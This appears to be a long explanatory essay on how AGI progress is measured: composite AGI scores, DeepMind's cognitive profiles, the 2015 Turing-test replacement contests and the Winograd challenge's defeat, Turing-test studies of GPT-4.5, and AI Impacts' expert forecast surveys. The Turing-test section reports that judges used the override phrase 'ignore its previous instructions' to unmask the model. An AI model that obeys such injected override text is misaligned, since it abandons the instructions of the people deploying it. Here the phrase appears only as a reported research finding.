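Suppose one system scores 100 per cent in nine domains and zero in long-term memory storage, for a total of (9 × 100 + 0) / 10 = 90. A second system that scores 90 per cent in every domain has the same total. The second could usually recall which topic it had discussed with a client yesterday, or apply a new balance-sheet format that somebody explained earlier in the week. The first would need to be told everything again each morning. Hendrycks and colleagues use almost the same example, and warn that a system like the first would have a form of amnesia despite its high score.

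Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, objects that equal weights let irrelevant strengths offset this kind of gap. A system that scores 90 per cent on speed gains nine points even if it cannot remember anything new. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) traces the problem to the arithmetic mean, which treats abilities as if one could substitute for another.

A geometric mean avoids this by multiplying the ten scores and taking the tenth root. The system with nine perfect scores and a zero would score zero overall, while the consistent system would still score 90. But GPT-4 and GPT-5 would both score zero, so the measure would show none of the progress between them. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* instead combines a range of averages, some of which penalise weak domains more than others. On this measure GPT-5 scores about 24 per cent.

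The choice of domains also affects the score. Long-term memory takes up two of the ten, storage and retrieval. Merging them and weighting all nine resulting domains equally would have given GPT-5 a total of 61. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026), which also draws on CHC theory, gives half its weight to sensing and movement. A disembodied program with perfect marks for reasoning would score only 50 per cent under that scheme, but could reach 100 under the definition by Hendrycks and colleagues, which does not require the ability to handle objects.

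Hendrycks and colleagues concede that other weights could be reasonable and that the total score can mislead, and they recommend publishing the ten separate scores alongside it. This answers the statistical complaint well but does not help much in practice, because a single number is easier to repeat than ten, and their own abstract gives only the totals.

### DeepMind's cognitive profiles

*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) lists ten faculties and does not combine them into a total score. Everyone on the team worked at Google DeepMind at the time, including Shane Legg, whose definition of intelligence Togelius had used. Eight of the faculties are basic: perception, generation (producing speech, text or movement), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (monitoring and controlling one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning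 and self-restraint. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, each draw on several of the basic ones.

Testing would have three stages:

1. The system attempts a wide range of tasks for each faculty. The questions stay private, and an independent group checks both the tasks and the results.
2. A large sample of adults does the same tasks under the same conditions. The sample should be representative of people with at least the equivalent of a high school education.
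3. Researchers calculate, for each faculty, the percentage of the people whom the system outperformed.

The result is a profile of ten separate percentages, with no weights or average, so a zero in memory would remain visible. A system below the human median in any faculty would probably struggle with some real tasks. One above the median in all ten would match at least half of the sample in each, and one at the 99th percentile in all ten would match almost everyone in each.

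Burnell and colleagues criticise earlier tests, including the one by Hendrycks and colleagues, for lacking robust comparisons with people. Their own protocol would provide these comparisons, but they have not yet carried it out, and the only profiles they published are of hypothetical systems. They also found large gaps in the existing tests for metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition. *Measuring progress toward AGI* (Burnell and Kelly, 2026) announced a contest on the data science platform Kaggle to create new ones. DeepMind's earlier scheme, Levels of AGI, has been applied to current systems, and Todd reports in *Do we already have AGI?* that even its 2025 update rated them as "emerging" but not yet "competent" AGI.

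The two frameworks also treat external aids differently. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that many of them disguise a weakness. For example, a model can seem to remember a long project if its developers feed the relevant documents back into its context window, the text it can take in at one time. Hendrycks and colleagues say this is expensive and stops working well over days or weeks of work. *Continual Learning*, a blog post on the same problem, gives the example of a home robot that cannot remember which plants it watered last week.

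Burnell and colleagues would test the whole system, including its built-in tools, and judge how well it keeps track of information, whatever method it uses. A robot that kept a written log of the plants could therefore do well on their memory tests, although Hendrycks and colleagues might still give it zero for storage. Burnell and colleagues acknowledge that if a system may search the internet during a history test, the test no longer measures its memory. They suggest that human participants should at least have the same tools.

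### Whether human categories fit machines

The main objection to tests based on psychometrics is that categories derived from differences among people need not describe machines. Goertzel's point about verbal analogies also applies to working memory. A person who can repeat a long list of digits backwards can probably hold other things in mind, but a program that can do the same might be able to handle only digits.

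Factor analysis can also miss abilities that people share. If every healthy adult can recall a conversation from that morning, their scores on a test of this ability will hardly differ, and the method will have nothing to group. A machine without the ability would still be at a serious disadvantage, so a list of the ways people differ may leave out some of the abilities that matter most.

Long-term memory shows how machines can depart from the human pattern. McGrew's list of broad abilities, as reproduced in *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution*, has a single entry for storing and retrieving memories. GPT-5 can retrieve a great deal that it learned in training, but scored zero for storing anything new. Hendrycks and colleagues scored storage and retrieval separately, so the categories can be adjusted once someone notices that a machine does not fit them.

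Some evidence suggests that AI systems have a general factor of their own. Hendrycks and colleagues cite Ilić and Gignac (2024) and Ren and colleagues (2024), who found that many capabilities of AI systems correlate highly with the amount of computing used to train them. This would explain why larger models tend to be better at many things. These findings do not show that AI abilities divide into the same ten groups as human abilities.

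Hendrycks and colleagues defend their approach by arguing that people are the only existing example of general intelligence. They also argue that testing narrow abilities separately makes it harder for a system's strengths to mask its weaknesses. They refer readers who doubt CHC theory to the published debate over its limitations. Their first argument is sound for testing whether a machine can do what people can do, since any such test must start from a list of what people can do. It is weaker for predicting what the machine will be able to do at work, because the abilities that predict a person's performance may not predict a machine's.

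Burnell and colleagues think it likely that some aspects of human cognition do not matter for machines, and that machines will have abilities people lack. Some machines already perceive their surroundings with lidar, which measures distance by laser. Language models also take in text directly, without seeing or hearing it, so the taxonomy needed a category with no exact human equivalent. Burnell and colleagues call the taxonomy a starting point and expect to revise it.

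Burnell and colleagues also predict that a system with a serious weakness in any of the ten faculties will probably fail at some real-world tasks that most people can do. A system that plans badly, for instance, should struggle with long jobs. If planning scores predicted success at such jobs across many different systems, that would be good evidence that the category suits machines as well as people. They say this testing still has to be done.

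## The contests proposed in 2015 to replace the Turing test

The 2012 roadmap ended with an invitation to other researchers to help write the tests it described. In January 2015 a different group tried to organise a championship, with rules, dates and prizes. They wanted to replace the Turing test, because a chatbot with very little understanding had just been credited with passing it.

### Eugene Goostman

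On 7 June 2014 the University of Reading held a Turing test at the Royal Society in London. According to the University of Reading's *Turing Test success marks milestone in computing history* (2014), a chatbot called Eugene Goostman became the first program to pass. Thirty judges each held five rounds of typed conversation, and in each round they talked to a person and a machine at the same time for five minutes. A program passed if it convinced more than 30 per cent of the judges it met that it was human. Goostman convinced ten of the thirty judges (33 per cent), the fewest it needed to pass.

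The pass mark matches the success rate that Turing forecast for about the year 2000. But he was predicting how far computers would get, not defining what would count as thinking.

Goostman's developers gave it the character of a 13-year-old boy from Odessa, Ukraine. One of them, Vladimir Veselov, said the boy's age made it reasonable for him not to know everything. When the computer scientist Scott Aaronson asked how many legs a camel has, the program answered something between two and four, maybe three. It declined to choose when he asked whether a shoebox or Mount Everest was bigger. Physics Today's *Competition claims a computer has passed the Turing test* (2014) reported three days after the event that critics saw the character as a way to mask odd responses.

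Gary Marcus, the critic of AlphaGo's successors, was then a professor at New York University. He responded with a New Yorker post proposing a test in which a program would watch any television show or online video and answer questions about it. His Scientific American article, *The Search for a New Test of Artificial Intelligence*, describes what happened next. Francesca Rossi, then president of the International Joint Conferences on Artificial Intelligence (IJCAI), read the post and suggested that she and Marcus create the test. Marcus and Rossi recruited Manuela Veloso, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University who had been president of the international RoboCup federation. The three first looked for a single replacement for Turing's test, but soon decided that intelligence, like athletic ability, needs several tests.

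About 50 researchers met at a workshop in Austin, Texas, on 25 January 2015 to discuss what the contests should be. Most of the 13 articles in the special issue of AI Magazine (2016) on the subject grew out of that workshop. The issue appeared in April 2016, a month after AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, but the project had begun more than a year earlier and was not prompted by Go.

### The proposed events

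The five best-known proposals differ greatly in how much they ask of a machine.

| Event | What the machine has to do | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Winograd Schema Challenge | Say what an ambiguous pronoun refers to | Language and common sense |
| Construction challenge, or "Ikea test" | Build something from a set of parts and explain what it did | Perception, reasoning, movement and language |
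| Comprehension challenge | Answer questions about unfamiliar videos, pictures or recordings | Understanding of events and people's motives |
| School science examinations | Answer the questions children get, in their original wording | Knowledge, reading and reasoning |
| I-athlon | Compete in a long series of events for a combined score | Breadth of ability |

Charles Ortiz, who ran an AI laboratory at the software company Nuance Communications, proposed the construction challenge. In one track, a robot would build a structure from a pile of parts, using spoken, written and illustrated instructions. In the other, it would receive toy blocks and increasingly open requests, such as to build a wall, then a house, then a garage attached to the house. Ortiz thought the test was almost impossible to game, since nobody could put instructions on the internet for building everything that has ever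 been built. He admitted that it would be hard to run in simulation because real objects slip.

Marcus worked on the comprehension challenge with Fei-Fei Li of Stanford University, who had proposed a similar test with pictures. Jia You (2015), previewing the workshop for the journal Science, gives Li's example of a half-empty coffee mug on a table. A program should be able to recognise the mug and also say that it is half empty because somebody drank from it.

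The I-athlon came from IBM. In *I-athlon*, Adams, Banavar and Campbell (2016) modelled it on the Olympic decathlon, where a competitor can lose every event to a specialist and still be the best all-round athlete. They listed 21 candidate events, including translation, planning, common-sense physics and understanding diagrams. Adams was also the first author of the 2012 roadmap, and Campbell is the Deep Blue team member who had explained why board games suit AI research.

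Computers would write and mark the I-athlon's tests. In one event, software would shuffle the frames of a video and the competitor would have to put them back in order. The score would be the fraction of frames in the right place, and the software could make the task harder by blurring or masking the frames. Large numbers of people would do the same tasks, probably on their phones, and their results would define four levels of human proficiency. A fifth level would be for superhuman performance. Each event would combine a few abilities to guard against the roadmap's "big switch statement", a bundle of narrow programs entered as one system.

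Other proposals resembled the Turing test less. In his article for the special issue, Hiroaki Kitano urged researchers to build a system that could make discoveries worthy of a Nobel Prize. Workshop participants also suggested a machine that could play a new video game as well as a 12-year-old, and one that could learn a topic and teach it as well as a human teacher.

### The organisers' rules for a good test

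Marcus, Rossi and Veloso (2016) complained in their editorial, *Beyond the Turing Test*, that the old test was too easy to game and rewarded deception, so their first requirement was that a machine should have to understand something. Some of the proposals made before the workshop did not meet this requirement. In Ortiz's original proposal, a judge rated how human the machine seemed as it moved a robotic arm and described what it was doing. Barbara Grosz of Harvard University wanted to put computers on teams with people and see whether the people failed to notice that they were working with machines.

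Participants added several more rules:

- The difficulty should be right. Stuart Shieber, also of Harvard, wanted contests that were beyond current systems but not hopelessly so. He compared a contest that was too hard to offering a prize for space flight in Leonardo da Vinci's time.
- Only open systems should win prizes, so that other researchers could study and reproduce them. This was Shieber's idea too.
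- Computers should generate the questions, so that nobody could prepare for particular ones. Guruduth Banavar and his colleagues at IBM argued for this.
- The standard should be adjustable. Marcus told Vice that a machine might have to match a child, an average adult or an expert, depending on how far the field had progressed.

Rossi said that passing the tests was only a means of advancing AI. That makes Shieber's rule about difficulty important, but the rule is hard to follow because somebody has to guess how far away a solution is. For the Winograd schemas, a solution turned out to be almost five years away.

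The organisers also put off the hardest requirement, that a single program enter all the events. Veloso told Vice that they did not expect this in the first year. A different specialised program could therefore have won each event, as separate programs had done at chess and Jeopardy!, and none would have had to be more general than Deep Blue.

### How a Winograd schema works

The computer scientist Hector Levesque proposed the Winograd Schema Challenge in 2011 and named it after Terry Winograd, whose 1972 doctoral thesis contains the first example. *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (Kocijan, Davis and colleagues, 2022) tells the challenge's history. Three of the article's five authors, Ernest Davis, Leora Morgenstern and Marcus, had helped develop the challenge, and the article is an unusually frank account of their own test's failure.

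A schema is a pair of sentences that differ by a word or two. The best-known pair is:

- The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it is too large.
- The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it is too small.

In the first sentence "it" means the trophy, and in the second it means the suitcase. Both sentences have the same grammar, so grammar cannot settle which is meant. People seem to rely on knowing that an object will not fit in a container if the object is too big or the container is too small. They do this so quickly that they rarely notice the ambiguity.

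The testers pick one sentence of each pair at random and ask what the pronoun refers to. This defeats simple tricks. A program that always chooses the most recently mentioned noun will be right about one sentence and wrong about the other, so over many pairs it will score about 50 per cent, the same as guessing.

Levesque also excluded pairs that a program could solve from the meanings of single words or from how often words appear together. The first rule excludes a sentence about women who stopped taking pills because "they" were pregnant, or carcinogenic, since pills cannot be pregnant and women cannot be carcinogenic. The second excludes a sentence about a racing car passing a school bus because "it" was going so fast. Racing cars are often mentioned with speed in print, so a program could pick the car without understanding why one vehicle overtakes another.

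These conditions made schemas hard to write. Davis wrote most of the original collection in the summer of 2010, working an hour a day for a month and writing about three an hour. Nobody found a reliable way to write good ones in bulk, and the published collection stopped at 150.

### The contest of July 2016

In 2014, before the workshop in Austin, Nuance agreed to sponsor a Winograd schema contest with a $25,000 prize. *The First Winograd Schema Challenge at IJCAI-16*, by Davis, Morgenstern and Ortiz, explains that schemas were scarce, so the first round used 60 ordinary sentences with ambiguous pronouns, mostly taken from books. In one, a donkey wishes that a wart on its leg would disappear, "and it did". Only systems that did well enough would go on to a second round of true Winograd schemas. To win, a system had to score at least 90 per cent in both rounds and come within five percentage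 points of human performance.

The organisers had first tested their material on 21 volunteers, who gave the intended answer 91 per cent of the time (Davis, Morgenstern and Ortiz, 2016, *Human tests of materials for the Winograd Schema Challenge 2016*). The organisers then kept the questions on which people agreed most reliably, which made the 90 per cent threshold fair.

Four teams entered six systems in the Winograd Schema Challenge. The official scores ranged from 19 to 29 correct answers out of 60, or 32 to 48 per cent. Unexpected punctuation in the question files had confused three systems, all by Quan Liu of the University of Science and Technology of China. With the files corrected, his best two scored 58 per cent. Ortiz told IEEE Spectrum's *Winograd Schema Challenge Results* that random answers would have scored 44 per cent, so even the corrected result was only about nine answers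 better than chance.

No system qualified for the second round of the Winograd Schema Challenge, the only round that used Winograd schemas, so the contest ended without a machine attempting one. No system won a consolation prize either, because the *Updated Winograd Schema Challenge Contest Rules* reserved those for systems that scored above 65 per cent.

The organisers planned another contest for 2018, but it did not take place. *Winograd Schema Challenge*, an online encyclopaedia entry and a weak source, says that too few teams were likely to enter. Nuance withdrew, and *The Winograd Schema Challenge*, a web page by Davis, Morgenstern and Ortiz, now warns visitors that there is no prize for any kind of achievement.

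### How language models defeated it

Researchers kept using the published schemas as a benchmark, and scores rose quickly in 2019. In May, Vid Kocijan and his colleagues reached 72.5 per cent on a standard set of 273 sentences, and in November a team led by Keisuke Sakaguchi reached 90.1 per cent. Human scores on the various collections of schemas are mostly between 90 and 96 per cent, so a machine roughly matched people only three years after the contest.

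Both teams took a language model already trained on a large amount of text and trained it further on problems about pronouns. Sakaguchi's team used RoBERTa, a model released that year, and WinoGrande, a collection of about 40,000 new problems that they had paid people online to write. They filtered part of the collection to remove questions that a program could answer from word associations. They hoped WinoGrande would remain difficult until machines acquired common sense. A later system scored 91 per cent on it, against 94 per cent for people.

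Did these programs have common sense? Kocijan and colleagues think not, and give several reasons.

Word associations are enough to answer 37 of the 273 questions, or 13.6 per cent. In one, a tree falls through the roof of a house and the owner has to get "it" repaired. A model can pick the roof simply because people often write about repairing roofs and hardly ever about repairing trees. In 2021, Yanai Elazar and his colleagues corrected for such flaws, for lenient scoring and for what models had picked up from their training data, and found that the models scored much lower.

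Kocijan and colleagues consider another mistake more serious. They had assumed that because people use common sense to interpret pronouns, a machine would have to as well. People had made the same kind of assumption about intuition and Go. A model trained on enough text can learn patterns that lead to the right pronoun but may be useless for anything else. Knowing that a large object will not fit into a small container should also help a robot pack a box, and a program that uses this fact only to interpret pronouns has not understood it in the way the test was meant to detect.

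The schemas also covered only a small part of common sense. They dealt with space, physical objects and social life, but included almost nothing on what one person knows about another's beliefs, and little on practical work such as farming or knitting. Test-takers also did not have to explain their answers. Researchers later built collections of correct and incorrect explanations, and found that models that answered a schema correctly often could not identify the correct explanation.

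Several people had warned about this. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter wrote to Davis in February 2011 that the challenge would inspire clever brute-force techniques but no progress on understanding. That April, the language researcher Eduard Hovy predicted that a smart graduate student would solve it, as Kocijan very nearly did. Dan Weld, another AI researcher, told the Austin workshop that people would find ways to game any narrow test.

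The evidence is strongest against models trained on many similar questions. It is weaker against GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, which scored 88.3 per cent without such training. Kocijan and colleagues acknowledge that Elazar's analysis does not cover models like GPT-3, but argue that GPT-3 still failed at other simple problems, including one that an AI researcher published in 1972. These failures show that its common sense was unreliable, but not that it had none. Their main conclusion still holds, because a high score on the schemas could not establish whether either kind of model had common sense.

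*Generalised Winograd Schema and its Contextuality* (2023) compares the fate of Winograd schemas to that of the Turing test, since machines could exploit weaknesses in both without having the intelligence the tests were meant to detect. Levesque had designed the schemas to avoid this problem. Kocijan and colleagues now doubt that any test made of many short, similar questions can measure common sense. They suggest longer tasks, such as giving free-form answers to questions about a whole document or carrying out a new job from spoken instructions, though these are much harder to mark.

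### Science examinations

Peter Clark and Oren Etzioni of the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence proposed school science examinations because they were cheap, plentiful and written by outsiders. In 2017, Etzioni was still using them to counter publicity about AI, pointing out that no program could score above 60 per cent on a test for 13- and 14-year-olds, while news reports said IBM's Watson was going to medical school.

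Two years later the institute's own system, Aristo, correctly answered 91.6 per cent of the questions on New York State's eighth-grade examination and more than 83 per cent on the one for the final year of school. A typical question is what happens to the particles in a block of iron when it melts. To answer it, a pupil has to know that melting involves heating and that particles move faster at higher temperatures.

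Clark, Etzioni and colleagues (2019) qualified this result in *From 'F' to 'A' on the N.Y. Regents Science Exams*. Aristo took only the multiple-choice questions without diagrams, which make up about a quarter of the eighth-grade paper. It could not have passed the whole examination, which also includes laboratory work. They did not claim that Aristo reasoned as a pupil would, but they did test whether it relied on shortcuts. A version that saw only the possible answers did badly. When they added four more wrong answers to each question, chosen to fool Aristo, its score fell by only about 10 per cent. These checks are better than any in the Winograd contest, and they suggest that the system was doing some kind of reasoning.

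Aristo combined eight methods, but most of its success came from language models, the strongest of which was built on RoBERTa. The same model therefore succeeded at two of the proposed events within a few months. The organisers had wanted several events because they expected each to measure a different part of intelligence. But the schemas and the examinations were very similar tasks for a language model, since both could be turned into a choice between short pieces of text.

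Davis had foreseen part of the problem. In the special issue, he proposed replacing examination papers with science questions that are easy for people and hard for computers, because examiners write for pupils and leave out what every pupil already knows.

### Furniture and the events that were never held

Before the workshop, in 2013, a team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had demonstrated IkeaBot, a pair of small wheeled robots with arms that put together an Ikea side table. In 2018 researchers at Nanyang Technological University in Singapore used two industrial arms to assemble the frame of an Ikea chair in about 20 minutes, though the researchers had programmed the order of the steps. Neither team's robots worked from the leaflet in the box or explained afterwards what they had done, and Ortiz wanted robots to do both. The household robots of 2026 can fold towels and load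 dishwashers in real homes, but this doesn't show that they could build a wardrobe from a diagram.

Ortiz's contest, the I-athlon, the comprehension challenge and the championship meant to unite them never took place. Before the workshop, Veloso had told Jia You, "If we don't move fast, it won't happen." The organisers had hoped to hold trial competitions by early 2016, starting with three or four events.

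The reasons were probably practical. The Winograd contest already had a sponsor, a set of questions and people to run it when the workshop adopted it, and anyone could mark the answers. Aristo's developers could use existing New York State examinations. The construction challenge needed robots, judges and a good deal of time. The I-athlon needed software to generate and mark every event, a secure site to run it on and thousands of human volunteers, and the proposal ended with an appeal for collaborators. Question-answering about pictures continued, but as a separate benchmark with its own annual contest. The surviving events were cheap to run, and a program could take both the schemas and the examinations without seeing or touching anything.

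### The Turing test in 2025

The Turing test outlasted most of the contests that the workshop proposed to replace it. In *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test*, Jones and Bergen (2024) used a simplified version in which each judge talked to only one partner. Judges thought GPT-4 was human 54 per cent of the time, and that real people were human 67 per cent of the time.

A year later they ran the harder version, in which a judge talks to a person and a machine side by side and decides which is the person. For *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, Jones and Bergen (2025) recruited 284 people, from among students and a website for research volunteers, and analysed 1,023 five-minute games. Judges chose OpenAI's GPT-4.5 over the real person 73 per cent of the time. Guessing would have given about 50 per cent, so the model seemed more human to them than the real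 people did. ELIZA, a simple 1960s chatbot included as a check, was chosen 23 per cent of the time.

This study is much better evidence than the Reading test because its pass mark is stricter, it included far more conversations, and its result held in both groups of participants. Reading's 30 per cent threshold looks very low, since ELIZA came within three points of it among the website's volunteers.

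But GPT-4.5, like Goostman, was playing a character. Jones and Bergen had instructed it to act as a shy young person who used slang and knew a lot about internet culture. When told only to convince the judge that it was human, it won 36 per cent of its games. The model was equally intelligent in both conditions, so the difference measures how well it played a part.

The judges did not often test its intelligence, either. They made small talk in 61 per cent of games, and asked about knowledge or tried to make the other party reason in only 12 per cent. They were most often right when they said something bizarre to see how the other party would react, or told it to ignore its previous instructions. When they explained their choices, they usually mentioned style, such as a typing error or a smooth conversation.

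Jones and Bergen treat the test as a measure of whether a machine can take a person's place without anyone noticing, which matters for fraud and for some jobs. They do not claim that GPT-4.5 has general intelligence, and researchers who define AGI did not treat the result as a sign that AGI had arrived. Seven months later, Hendrycks and his colleagues, including Marcus, published a definition that gives no points for passing as a person. DeepMind's 2026 framework does not include imitating a human among its faculties either.

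## The task list AI Impacts drew up after AlphaGo

Most of the contests proposed in 2015 needed sponsors, judges and equipment, and never took place. AI Impacts, a project that studies forecasts about AI, collected tasks so that it could ask researchers when machines would be able to do them, which didn't require staging any tests. It has since asked researchers nearly the same questions in four surveys, and it published the results of the latest in September 2026. Many of the dates that researchers gave in the first survey, in 2016, have now passed.

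### From a request for help to 32 tasks

Katja Grace, who leads AI Impacts, published her request on 30 March 2016, two weeks after AlphaGo's match against Lee Sedol. In *Concrete AI tasks bleg* (2016), whose last word is bloggers' slang for a plea for help, she asked for tasks that AI could not yet do but might achieve before it surpassed people at everything. Beating a top Go player in a five-game match, she wrote, "would have been a good example until recently". She wanted the tasks to:

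- come from every part of AI research
- range from things machines could nearly do to very hard ones
- resemble fairly narrow existing projects, so that researchers could think about them easily
- depend on specific technical problems, such as learning from a single example
- be connected with large changes in the world, such as the replacement of all drivers.

Grace preferred narrow projects and illustrated this with two contests. Winning a 5 km race on two legs suited her purpose better than winning an interpretive dance-off, because it was close to what robot builders were already attempting and the dance-off would take a broader mixture of skills. This preference can conflict with the wish for tasks that matter. For example, the final list includes beating people at the video game Angry Birds, which was already the goal of an annual AI competition but would change very little outside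 it.

The post contained 13 draft tasks, and all of them have recognisable descendants in the final list. Several changed considerably:

- A gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils, became a top performance in the Putnam competition, which is for undergraduates.
- Recognising a new object after about ten examples became recognising it after one.
- Transcribing speech in a quiet room became transcribing it in a noisy one.
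- Proving theorems fit for mathematics journals became proving theorems fit for the top journals, and the machine now had to come up with the theorems as well.
- The StarCraft program lost its human-like limit on moves per second, but had to play from a video of the screen.
- The 5 km race moved from rough terrain to city streets.

Most of these changes made the tasks harder. The team also interviewed machine learning researchers while developing the survey. The new tasks included folding laundry, writing a school history essay and composing a hit song. The list also included Go again, but required the program to beat the best players after training on no more games than they have played. AlphaGo had needed thousands of times as many games.

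AI Impacts' *Concrete AI tasks for forecasting* (2016) gives the full wording of all 32 tasks. Eight involve playing games or explaining game moves, and three require a robot to do something physical. Most of the rest involve language, images, mathematics or music. Games therefore made up a much smaller share of this list than of the lists journalists published during AlphaGo's match.

### How researchers gave their forecasts

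AI Impacts and its partners ran the first survey in May and June 2016. They wrote to 1,634 people who had published at two leading machine learning conferences the year before, and 352 (21 per cent) replied. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reported the results. Each person answered questions about only a few tasks, to keep the survey to about 12 minutes, and at least 24 people considered each task.

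Half the respondents gave the dates by which they thought a task would have a 10, 50 and 90 per cent chance of being possible. The other half gave the probability that it would be possible in 10, 25 and 50 years. The researchers then fitted a smooth curve to each person's three answers, showing how the probability rises over time, and averaged the curves. The group's forecast is the year in which the average reaches 50 per cent.

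A single year can hide a lot of disagreement. Suppose half the respondents were sure a task would become possible in 2020 and the other half were sure it would take until 2060. The average probability would reach 50 per cent in 2020 and stay there for 40 years, although no respondent thought the chance was 50 per cent.

Respondents to the first survey expected 20 of the 32 tasks to become possible within ten years, a period that ended in the summer of 2026. Grace and her co-authors welcomed these near-term predictions because the results would be evidence of how reliable the experts were.

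### The four surveys

AI Impacts also asked some respondents when high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) would arrive, which it defines as unaided machines being able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. It asked others when machines would be able to do every occupation better and more cheaply. The table gives the year by which each group thought there was an even chance of this happening.

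| Survey | Respondents | HLMI | All occupations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 (21% of those contacted) | 2061 | 2138 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 (15%) | 2047 | 2116 |
| 2024 | 1,580 analysed, from 2,052 replies (10%) | 2042 | 2098 |

The 2022 forecast for HLMI sometimes appears as 2059, the year reported in AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* (2022). The team later improved its code and data cleaning, which changed the result by a year.

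*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reported the third survey, from October 2023. The survey covered six publication venues instead of two and added seven tasks, including fine-tuning a language model and installing the electrical wiring in a new home. The forecast date for HLMI moved 13 years earlier in about 14 months, a period in which OpenAI released ChatGPT and GPT-4. The wider choice of venues does not seem to explain the change, because respondents from the original two conferences had very similar opinions to the rest.

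*Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* is AI Impacts' report on the fourth survey, for which the team collected answers in December 2024. AI Impacts describes it as the largest survey of AI researchers at the time, but the previous one had more respondents. According to the Hungarian news site Portfolio, the team sent 19,874 invitations and later removed people it had invited by mistake. Portfolio also reports that the expected time until HLMI fell from 45 years in the first survey to 18 in the fourth. Eight of those 27 years passed between the surveys, so the expected date moved 19 years earlier. The answers were more than 18 months old when AI Impacts published them, and they predate the mathematical results of 2025.

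The surveys had mostly different respondents, so the changes between them do not necessarily mean that individuals changed their minds. In a separate survey in late 2019, Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues put the question again to some of the same people who had answered in 2016 (*Forecasting AI Progress*, 2022). These respondents' combined forecast for human-level AI moved from 2062 to 2076. The group was small and the change was not statistically significant, but there was no sign then of the rapid shift towards earlier dates that came after ChatGPT.

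### What happened to ten of the tasks

Whether a forecast was right depends on what "feasible" means. The 2023 survey defined a task as feasible if one of the best-resourced laboratories could do it within a year of deciding to try, whether or not any laboratory would want to. A demonstration therefore proves that a task is feasible, though it may have been feasible for some time before. The lack of a demonstration is much weaker evidence that a task is infeasible, especially if the task would bring a company neither money nor prestige.

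The table uses a stricter test, whether a machine has publicly done what the wording describes. The third column shows how the forecast changed between the 2022 and 2023 surveys among respondents who gave dates for fixed probabilities. A plus sign means the forecast moved earlier.

| Task | Forecast in 2016 | Change, 2022 to 2023 (years) | Position in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Play new levels of Angry Birds better than the best human players | 2019 | +0.2 | Not met |
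| Beat the best StarCraft II players at least half the time, using a video of the screen | 2022 | −0.5 | Not met |
| Fold laundry as well and as fast as the median clothing shop employee | 2022 | +0.7 | Not met |
| Assemble any LEGO set from its pieces and instructions, using robot hardware that is not specialised | 2024 | −0.4 | Not met |
| Write concise, efficient, readable Python code for simple algorithms such as quicksort, given only a specification and examples | 2024 | +2.5 | Probably met, but never tested as worded |
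| Compose a song good enough to reach the US Top 40, and output it as a complete audio file | 2027 | +2.6 | Unclear |
| Beat the fastest human runners over 5 km of city streets, in a two-legged robot body | 2028 | +3.5 | Probably met, but never tested as worded |
| Write a novel or short story good enough to make the New York Times best-seller list | 2049 | +6.1 | Not met |
| Do as well as the best human entrants in the Putnam competition | 2050 | +2.9 | Met, on a developer's figures |
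| Routinely and autonomously prove theorems publishable in top mathematics journals, and generate the theorems | 2059 | −0.1 | Unclear |

"Not met" means that no public result is known to satisfy the task's wording, though a leading laboratory might succeed if it tried.

Grace and colleagues give exact 2023 forecasts for only a few tasks in their text. Respondents expected theorem-proving to take 22 years, until 2045. The other nine tasks in the table are not among the six that respondents expected to take longer than ten years, so their forecasts were no later than 2033. The forecasts for the bestseller and the Putnam competition had therefore moved at least 16 years earlier since 2016.

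**Mathematics.** The clearest success is the Putnam competition. In November 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that its model DeepSeekMath-V2 had scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 paper, on which the best human entrant scored 90. The model worked on the problems after the contest, using a great deal of computing power, and the figure comes from its developer. But with a 28-point lead, the model could lose many points to stricter marking and still beat the best human. AI systems also achieved Grace's original version of the task in July 2025, when Google DeepMind and OpenAI both announced gold-medal scores on that summer's International Mathematical Olympiad problems.

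The theorem task is harder to judge. AI systems have produced proofs that were new to mathematicians, but the task also requires a system to choose what to prove, work autonomously and routinely meet the standard of the best journals of 2016. A person who picks a promising problem and gives it to a model has already done part of the task. Journals can take a year or more to review a difficult proof, so their verdicts will lag behind what the systems can do.

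Language models have been able to write sorting programs easily for several years, but that may not satisfy the list's coding task as worded. The task gives the system only a specification of a sorted list and several examples of lists undergoing quicksort, and a model trained on public code has already seen quicksort many times. A faithful test would need an algorithm that was not in the model's training data. Models would probably pass such a test, since they now solve much harder programming problems.

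**Running.** In April 2026 a humanoid robot built by the Chinese company Honor reportedly completed a half-marathon in Beijing in 50 minutes and 26 seconds, several minutes faster than the human world record. It averaged about 12 minutes per 5 km, faster than any person has run that distance. No robot has yet raced the fastest runners over 5 km, as the task requires, but Honor's robot would almost certainly win if it stayed upright.

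**Songs and books.** AI-generated songs have appeared on specialised American charts, including one for country music downloads, but those charts require far fewer sales than the Top 40. The phrase "good enough" is also hard to apply, because a song's success depends on promotion and the singer's fame as well as its quality. The bestseller task has the same weakness. A song or book could also succeed without being counted if its author concealed that an AI wrote it.

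DeepMind's StarCraft program beat professionals, but it received game data directly instead of working from video. The robots that folded towels in unfamiliar homes in 2026 still failed often, and they were not compared with shop employees. The LEGO task requires a robot that can build any set, so a demonstration with a few bricks is not enough. No program is known to have beaten the best human players in the Angry Birds competition, although respondents expected that task to be achieved soonest.

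Some of these tasks fare better under the survey's own definition. A laboratory with the resources to train a leading model could probably build an excellent Angry Birds player within a year, which would make the task feasible. It could probably have done so in 2019 too, but there is no way to check. Folding laundry is different, because several well-funded companies have been trying hard to build household robots.

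### Whether the forecasts were late or early

Both kinds of error are common, and the tasks with the earliest forecast dates tend to be the late ones. Five of the ten tasks were forecast for 2024 or earlier, and only the Python task is probably done. The other four are overdue, Angry Birds by seven years. Among the tasks with later dates, the Putnam result came 25 years early and the running result about two years early.

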